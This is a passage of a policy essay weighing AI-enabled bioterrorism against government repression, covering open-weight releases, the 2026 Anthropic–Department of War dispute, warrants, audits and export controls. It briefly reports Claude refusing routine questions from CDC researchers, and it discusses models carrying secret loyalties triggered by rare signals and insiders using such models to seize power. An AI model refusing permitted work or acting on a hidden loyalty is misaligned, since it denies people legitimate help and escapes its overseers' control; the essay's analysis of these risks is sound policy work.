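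*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause roughly 100,000 more deaths a year on average. Most of these come from a rise of somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid. A rise of exactly 0.1 points in the chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the rest must come from the rise being larger than 0.1 points and from pandemics deadlier than Covid. The paper describes the estimate as quite uncertain, and one commenter thought 0.1 per cent was too low.

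His estimate also depends on defences being weak. Companies that make DNA to order could check their customers' orders and identities, which he thinks might remove most of the risk as long as AI only helps amateurs use known methods. Developers could also filter virology out of a model's training data. He guesses that this would cut the risk by only a half or two-thirds, because a determined user could train the knowledge back in.

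### An example with invented numbers

Expected deaths are the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The numbers below are invented, though the first line resembles the estimate above.

| Event | Chance each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state attack with an engineered pathogen | 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |
| The same attack, but less likely | 0.01% | 100 million | 10,000 |
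| AI-enabled mass killing by a government | 1% | 5 million | 50,000 |

If the non-state attack has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, its expected harm is twice that of the government's mass killing, but if the chance is 0.01 per cent, its expected harm is a fifth as large. The two are equal at 0.05 per cent, or one chance in 2,000 each year.

Current evidence cannot reliably show which side of that line the true chance falls on, and waiting would not help much. If the yearly chance of an attack were 0.1 per cent, the chance of going the next eighty years without one would be 92 per cent. If it were 0.01 per cent, the chance would be over 99 per cent. After eighty years without an attack, people still could not say with any confidence which figure had been right.

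The table's figure for governments is equally open to challenge. By Rummel's figures, governments killed an average of about 1.5 million of their own people a year between 1900 and 1987. Even a fifth of that would be about 300,000 a year, six times the figure in the table. But a few regimes did most of that killing, without AI. The figure in the table is meant to cover only killing that AI makes possible, which is much harder to estimate from history.

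### What expected deaths leave out

A government can do terrible things to people without killing them. Suppose that 100 million people live under intense AI surveillance, and that this makes each year of their lives 1 per cent worse than a year in freedom. The annual loss is then equal to a million years of life, or 25,000 early deaths if each costs 40 years of life on average. If each year is 3 per cent worse, the loss is equal to 75,000 deaths, which would raise the government's total in the example from 50,000 to 125,000, above the total for the more likely terrorist attack.

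Leaving repression out of the calculation amounts to converting fear into deaths at a rate of zero, which is harder to defend than 1 or 3 per cent. Many people will reject any fixed rate, and 3 per cent is no easier to defend than 1. Lock-in would add people not yet born to the calculation, perhaps over many generations.

A count of deaths also leaves out some of the harm that terrorists could do. Survivors of a pandemic may have lasting illnesses, and an extreme pathogen could threaten civilisation, whose loss would also affect future generations.

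The two dangers are also connected, because a terrible attack could lead to the intense surveillance that Hendrycks and colleagues warned of in 2023. Someone worried mainly about repression therefore has a reason to want strong protection against bioterrorism, as long as it does not require much surveillance.

### Total harm and added harm

Whether to restrict an AI capability depends on how much harm the restriction prevents and how much it adds. The calculations so far compare the total harm from states with the total from non-state actors. That comparison does not settle the question, because a restriction on terrorists leaves most of what governments do unchanged.

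A restriction reduces expected harm if

fall in harm from non-state actors > rise in harm from governments

Suppose that keeping a capability out of public hands lowers the chance of the pathogen attack from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, preventing 90,000 expected deaths a year. If governments would kill 50,000 people a year with AI whether or not the public had the capability, those deaths do not affect the comparison, and nor would a million. It would therefore still make sense to keep the pathogen from everybody else even if governments were by far the more dangerous of the two.

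Now suppose the restriction also raises the yearly chance of a mass killing by the government from 1 to 1.5 per cent. That adds 25,000 expected deaths, so the restriction still prevents 65,000 overall. If the chance rises to 3 per cent instead, the restriction adds 100,000 expected deaths, which is more than the 90,000 it prevents.

So the record of state violence counts against a restriction only if the restriction makes such violence more likely. It could do this by giving the government new powers over its people, or by depriving citizens of tools they could use to resist.

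Restricting the publication of powerful models can also reduce harm from governments. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that models published by Meta were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence forbade it. A commenter on the essay about open weights argues that North Korea probably could not build a leading model but might be able to adapt one that others had released. If that is right, publishing powerful models also helps some repressive governments, and withholding them would make repression a little harder in countries that can neither build nor buy good models, though it would make no difference to the United States or China.

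### Does denying terrorists AI give governments new powers?

The answer depends on what officials have to watch. To screen orders for synthetic DNA, they need cooperation from manufacturers and some information about customers. Few journalists or trade unionists order viral genes, so the records would be almost useless to a secret police. Qi Haotian, writing in the Brookings collection, argues that AI design tools are most dangerous when laboratory oversight is weak and materials also move easily across borders. If so, a government could prevent much of the harm by tightening rules on laboratories and materials, without monitoring what people type into chatbots.

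Monitoring the use of AI itself is riskier for citizens. A company that must check every customer's identity and report suspicious questions about viruses has most of what it would need to report suspicious questions about the president. China already requires the identity checks. A democratic government could limit reporting to a short list of biological topics, but a later government could extend the list.

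These powers can also grow quickly. In 2026 the US government reportedly used export-control law to restrict access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, because it feared that users could get around their safeguards. Anthropic had to restrict access for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were American. AI companies therefore have a reason to collect proof of identity from all their users, so that next time they can exclude only some of them.

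Chip restrictions fall between the two. A government that tracks large shipments to data centres learns little about individuals. If small computers could one day run equally dangerous models, tracking large shipments would no longer be enough, and officials might want to inspect what people run at home.

The same difficulty could arise in biology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that some future technology might be so destructive and so easy to misuse that only very intrusive surveillance could prevent disaster. If anyone could make a lethal virus in a kitchen within a few days, checks on laboratories and DNA suppliers would fail. Society would then face a real choice between terrorism and repression, and the historical record of governments should weigh heavily in that choice. For now, an attacker needs materials, equipment and time, so officials have something to check besides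 private conversations.

### Does it take tools away from citizens?

Citizens lose almost nothing if pathogen design is withheld from them, since they could not use a virus to defend themselves against the police. The case is less clear for hacking. A model that finds weaknesses in software could help a dissident secure her phone, or help a newspaper show that the police have been breaking into phones. It could also help a criminal gang shut down a hospital. A general-purpose model is useful to an opposition in many more ways, and withholding it altogether would remove those uses along with the dangerous ones.

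Developers can sometimes separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones, for example by leaving specialist virology out of a public model. Özcan and colleagues propose several tiers of access instead of a simple choice between open and closed models, with developers releasing a model more openly as they gather evidence that it is safe. Citizens would then lose little, unless the tests became a pretext for holding back everything useful.

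Restricting only the most advanced models might also harm citizens less than one would expect. A commenter in the discussion of open weights had looked at safety research and found little sign that researchers outside the companies used the largest open models. They mostly used much smaller ones, which are cheap to run. Opposition groups would probably use smaller models too, since few could afford the computing power to run a leading model on a large scale.

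The essay on open weights nonetheless argues that open models have benefits to weigh against deaths from bioterrorism. They let outsiders study how AI systems work, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help people notice and oppose an attempt to seize power with it. Because the essay's main concern is that humans will lose control of AI altogether, it concludes that the benefits of publishing models that can help amateurs carry out such attacks probably outweigh even 100,000 deaths a year. It admits that the benefits are uncertain and does not advocate for such releases, which it describes as paying "a large tax in blood". It does not extend this conclusion to models that could greatly speed up research on new biological weapons or on AI itself.

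His view also shows that the two conditions can count against restriction even where the danger from terrorists is real. But it rests mostly on how open models might help AI safety research. Someone who cared only about repression would need evidence that public access to the most dangerous models restrains governments, and so far there is very little.

Restriction may also achieve less than the example assumes. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and they expected the gap to shrink. One company can publish what another considers too dangerous, so a rule that binds only some developers may merely delay the spread of a capability. The delay is still useful if governments use it to improve DNA screening and stockpile vaccines. If they use it mainly to build systems for identifying every user, citizens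 could remain subject to those systems long after the restricted models had become freely available.

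## What would protect citizens from their own government's AI?

If governments are to hold AI that other people are forbidden to have, their citizens need protections that the government cannot cancel at will. Many proposals work only while the government means well. A ban on domestic mass surveillance, for example, does little if the only people who can check compliance work for the interior minister. Each proposal therefore needs someone who would enforce it if the government broke it.

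### Choosing recipients by how they treat their own people

People who argue from deterrence rank possible holders of dangerous AI by whether threats can restrain them. Suppliers could add a second requirement, that a government be accountable to its own people. Norway would meet both requirements, China would meet only the first, and a terrorist group would meet neither.

The second requirement cannot keep AI from the United States or China, which build their own. It could matter for the many governments that have to buy or borrow AI. For them, the enforcer would be a foreign supplier, which a repressive government cannot arrest or dismiss. But suppliers also want money and allies, and democracies have sold weapons to friendly dictators for decades.

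Somebody would have to measure accountability. Freedom House, an American organisation, scores countries every year on political rights and civil liberties, and the V-Dem project in Sweden asks experts about details such as whether governments obey their courts. These scores would do as a first filter, but they describe whole countries, while access goes to particular agencies. A public health institute that wants help with vaccines and a police force that wants to search phone records can belong to the same government, and a supplier should not treat them alike. More specific evidence would include:

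- whether a judge must approve a search before officials run it, and how often judges refuse
- whether somebody outside the agency keeps the record of searches
- whether an opposition party has won a national election recently and taken office
- whether any official has lost a job or gone to prison for misusing surveillance

A government could meet the first two conditions on paper. The last is harder to fake, although a country that has never punished anyone may have few offenders or may be failing to catch them.

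A democracy may also deteriorate after it receives the capability. Suppose that each recipient has a 1 per cent chance a year of becoming repressive. Over twenty years, that adds up to 18 per cent for one country. If ten countries receive the capability and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one turns repressive is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. A supplier should therefore expect this to happen and plan for it. It can close the account if it runs the model itself, but once it has handed over the weights, it can withhold only the next version. A remote off switch would solve this, but no defence ministry wants a foreign company to be able to turn off its systems during a war.

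Licences could instead expire unless the recipient's legislature renewed them. This would end access for a ruler who shut down parliament, but not for one who controlled it.

### Two conditions that Anthropic would not drop

Suppliers can also set conditions on how their AI is used, even by their own government. The American AI company Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

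According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The agreement's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

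That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for three months.

Amodei argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons on the narrower ground that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes kill people. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

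The department held that the military, not a company, should decide how to use a tool within the law. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services permit any lawful use. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. A general would understandably dislike having to make that call.

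On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

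Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

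Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of speech, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. The first statute concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and she found no reason to believe that Anthropic would do so. The department had granted the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both restrictions were in force. She accepted that the department may buy AI from whomever it likes.

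The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority read the second statute as covering suppliers who mean no harm, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also thought the department acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and saw no connection with the company's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that this view conflicts with Lin's finding of retaliation.

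In late November 2026 both rulings still stood. Lin's order blocked the first designation, but the second still allowed the department to exclude Claude from its contracts. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government had urged the court to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

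Both cases concerned how the government may treat a supplier, not whether it may use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that two civil liberties groups filed a joint brief, but the people the government might watch were not parties. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a company's financial losses against interference with the military during a war.

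Even a complete victory for Anthropic would give citizens only modest protection, because the limits were promises in a contract. The company could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. If officials had broken the agreement, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone disclosed it. The company could then have sued or refused to supply the next model, which would be a real setback for a government but would not stop the surveillance already under way.

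### Should a company set the limits?

Many people who dislike mass surveillance will still be uneasy about a company deciding what an elected government may do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. According to its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argued that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a vendor that can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

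Voters did not elect Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and cannot remove him. A company that forbids the use of its AI for surveillance could later forbid its use to support an ally, or favor one political party. The head of an AI company with a veto over the army would be one of the few people who might use AI to seize power, so anyone who worries about that risk should take this concern seriously.

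The argument seems right about who should have the final say, but it does not show that a supplier must accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic declined to sell its product for two purposes, and the department could buy from another supplier. An elected government also includes a legislature. Under "all lawful uses", lawyers who work for the executive decide first, and often in secret, what the law allows. If Amodei is right that the law has fallen behind, these lawyers could honestly conclude that it allows a great deal.

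The case for democratic control is a case for Congress to write the limits on the government's use of AI itself. Limits set by statute would apply to every supplier, and no company would have to risk its business to defend them.

Congress has begun to address AI in weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026), and a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). But Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the bill in July in protest at the war with Iran, and it had not advanced by October. Even if it became law, Kelly's provision would not resolve the dispute about surveillance.

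### Warrants, votes and budgets

Warrant requirements force officials to persuade a judge before they search somebody's home or messages. An agency can use AI to get round this without breaking any rule, because it can learn a lot by combining records it already holds or has bought. If it has the location data of a million phones, for example, a model could work out who goes to which mosque, union office or lover's flat without any search that a judge has to approve.

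A legislature could close this gap by requiring a judge's approval before an agency runs a model on the records of a whole population. It could also have the court keep the log of searches, so that officials could not edit it. The entries would need to be precise, unlike the vague reasons American police have recorded for searching number-plate camera records.

If the executive ignores the law, the legislature has few ways to make it obey. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress cannot legally enforce its statutes on a disobedient executive and has to rely on oversight, its control of money and, ultimately, impeachment. The administration has already refused to follow some of Congress's directions on defence, and has said that Congress lacks the authority to limit its power.

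The elections of November 2026 made oversight more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and have promised investigations into surveillance and government technology, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Passing a new law against the president's wishes would still be hard. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need the support of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

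Refusing money is easier, because either chamber can block a spending bill. This works well against a fleet of armed drones or a new data centre, but less well against software. Watching a city used to take thousands of clerks, whose salaries showed up in a budget, but a licence to run a model over existing records might cost too little for anyone in Congress to notice.

### AI that refuses, and people who check it

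The Washington ruling also affects the proposal to train AI to refuse unlawful orders. The majority accepted past refusals by Claude as evidence of risk, and took seriously the department's fear that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe describes one of these incidents, in which Claude would not answer questions from researchers at a government agency. Lin gave what seems to be the same incident much less weight. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

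The majority concluded that the way a company trains its model could constrain military operations even if the company cannot change the model afterwards. On that reasoning, the department might treat a model trained to refuse illegal orders as a supply chain risk, though the court did not have to decide that question. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government may now be able to use the statute against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A cautious company may therefore avoid building in such restrictions.

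A law requiring such refusals would largely remove this risk, because the department could hardly exclude a supplier for obeying Congress. Before the government bought a model, an independent tester could check whether it refused a set of plainly illegal orders. The tester would also have to check the copies in use, because an agency with the weights could retrain the model.

**Audits for secret loyalties.** The department and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model before they approve it, which protects the department from the supplier. To protect citizens, someone also needs to test whether the model is secretly loyal to the president or a minister, and the testers should not work for that official.

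Asking the model questions is unlikely to reveal a hidden loyalty. Suppose that it shows itself only after a signal that appears in one prompt in a billion. An auditor who tries a million random prompts has a chance of finding it of

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 per cent. Auditors therefore need to see the training data and a record of everyone who changed the model. For military systems they would also need security clearances, which the executive grants, so a president could choose his own auditors by refusing to clear the others. A legislature could avoid this by writing a right of access into law for a few auditors of its own.

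The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 does not fill this gap. The Associated Press and Forbes described it as voluntary and said it covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms put no limit on what the government does with AI, and Trump was to name the person who oversees the accord. An external auditor might still catch an executive who was building a secret loyalty into his company's models.

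If one company provides all of an army's AI, anyone who secretly makes that AI loyal to them could control the whole army. Buying from several independent companies, and having their systems check each other, makes this much harder.

But the same policy weakens suppliers who want to restrain the government. Suppose that each company has a 50 per cent chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance. A government with one supplier has an even chance of getting help. With five suppliers who decide independently, its chance of finding at least one willing company is

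1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

or 97 per cent. Something like this happened in February, when OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memorandum, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", though he was hardly a neutral observer. More suppliers therefore protect citizens from a coup by a company insider but not from an ordinary decision by the government to watch them, unless a law binds all the suppliers equally.

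Citizens would be better protected if courts, legislatures and opposition parties had access to AI about as good as the government's. A judge needs it to review an agency's surveillance program, and an opposition party needs it to find what is hidden in a 2,000-page bill. Exclusive access to the best systems is also one way a leader could take over a state.

A legislature that relies on the executive to buy its AI could lose access just when the two are in conflict, so it should sign its own contracts and pay for them from its own budget. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of the American government through a contract with the General Services Administration, a purchasing agency in the executive branch. When Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, the GSA immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. It is unclear whether any court or congressional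 office lost access as a result. Opposition parties also need access that does not depend on the executive, perhaps through public funding that the majority cannot withdraw between elections.

### Controls on exporting surveillance tools

Most of these measures need judges or legislators who can defy the government, so they offer little to people who live under a dictatorship. Foreign governments could still deny export licences for AI tools sold to the dictatorship. They would not have to risk a war to do so, and unlike most economic sanctions, these export controls would mainly affect the police.

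In 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to several Chinese surveillance companies, including Hikvision and SenseTime, because of their role in Xinjiang. European Union rules from 2021 allow member states to require a licence for exports of surveillance technology that might be used for internal repression.

Export controls probably help most in poorer countries that cannot build their own systems, and least in China, which makes most of the technology its police use and sells it to other countries. If democracies refuse to sell facial recognition to a military regime, a Chinese company may supply it instead. General-purpose AI is harder to control. A language model that sorts customer complaints can also sort intercepted messages, and anyone can download an open-weight model without an export licence. Physical goods can get through too. Lau and colleagues report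 allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, helped to supply restricted AI chips to China.

Export controls also do not protect citizens of the exporting country, because a government can ban exports of a system that its own police use.

### Putting tools in citizens' own hands

Citizens could instead provide some of the protection themselves. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argued for speeding up the development of technologies that favour defence over attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, more secure software and encryption, and tools that help people judge what is true online. He thinks it is easier for people to stay free where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland.

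His proposal handles enforcement better than most. If a phone encrypts its messages properly, the police cannot read them all in transit, whatever the government wants and however good its language models are. No judge or foreign government has to act. The government can still ban the app or cut off the network. The police can still seize a phone, threaten its owner or film him in the street, but they have to do this one person at a time, which is too expensive for mass surveillance.

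Buterin's approach is most convincing for technologies like vaccines and air filters, which can hardly hurt anyone, but these protect people from pathogens rather than from the police. Other technologies are less clearly defensive, and models that find weaknesses in software are an obvious example.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that each citizen control a share of computing power. They expect AI chips to become a basis of national power because AI agents turn capital into labour. By the same reasoning, if chips do most of the work within a country, people who have lost their leverage as workers might regain some by owning chips.

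Suppose that citizens' shares make up half of a country's computing power, and that 30 per cent of citizens withdraw theirs in protest. The country loses

0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

or 15 per cent of its computing power, which a government would certainly notice. But whether they could withdraw it depends on where the chips are. If they sit in a few large data centres, the government can order the operators to ignore the owners, or send soldiers. A share would then be a legal right like any other, only as safe as the courts that uphold it. If people keep the chips at home, the government would have to go from door to door to collect them. Home computers are much less useful for running the largest models, though, and a government can buy more chips for itself.

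Rules would also need to limit the permanent sale of shares. Otherwise, many poor people would sell theirs, and a few companies or the state could end up with most of the shares.

### Which measures conflict with keeping weapons from terrorists?

Some of these measures put AI into more hands, and others only limit the hands that already hold it.

| Measure | Effect on keeping weapons-relevant AI from terrorists |
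|---|---|
| Accountability as a condition of access | Helps, because fewer governments hold the capability |
| Warrants, legislative oversight and suppliers' conditions | Little or none, if officials can still get warrants against suspects |
| Training AI to refuse unlawful orders | None |
| Audits | Slight conflict, because more people see secret material |
| Access for courts, legislatures and opposition parties | Little conflict if their models lack specialist virology and hacking skills |
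| Several independent suppliers | Some conflict, because thieves have more targets |
| Export controls on surveillance tools | Helps slightly, because the same officials can watch for both kinds of sale |
| Vaccines, air filters and secure software | Helps, because attacks do less damage |
| Encrypted messaging | Some conflict, because terrorists use it too |
| Citizens' shares of computing power in data centres | Little conflict if operators can screen for dangerous uses |
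| Powerful AI chips in people's homes | Serious conflict, because nobody can easily track them |

Having more suppliers can greatly increase the risk of theft. If each company has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing its model weights to thieves, the chance that at least one of five does is nearly 10 per cent. Strict security rules for all five would reduce this risk. Screening how people use shared data centres is as open to abuse as reporting suspicious questions put to chatbots, so a court should be able to inspect the operators' list of forbidden uses.

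In a country with working courts and a legislature that can block the government, most of the useful measures are compatible with nonproliferation. The government can keep AI that designs pathogens away from the public and still need a warrant to search a million phones. People in a dictatorship cannot count on warrants, so the most useful items in the table for them are export controls, encryption and privately held computers that the police would have to physically seize. Encryption and privately held computers also make it harder to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Encryption is probably worth that risk, since billions of people already rely on it and terrorists would find a way to use it anyway. The case for private ownership of chips powerful enough to run a model that can design a pathogen is much weaker, because people in a dictatorship could do most of what they need with less powerful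 ones.
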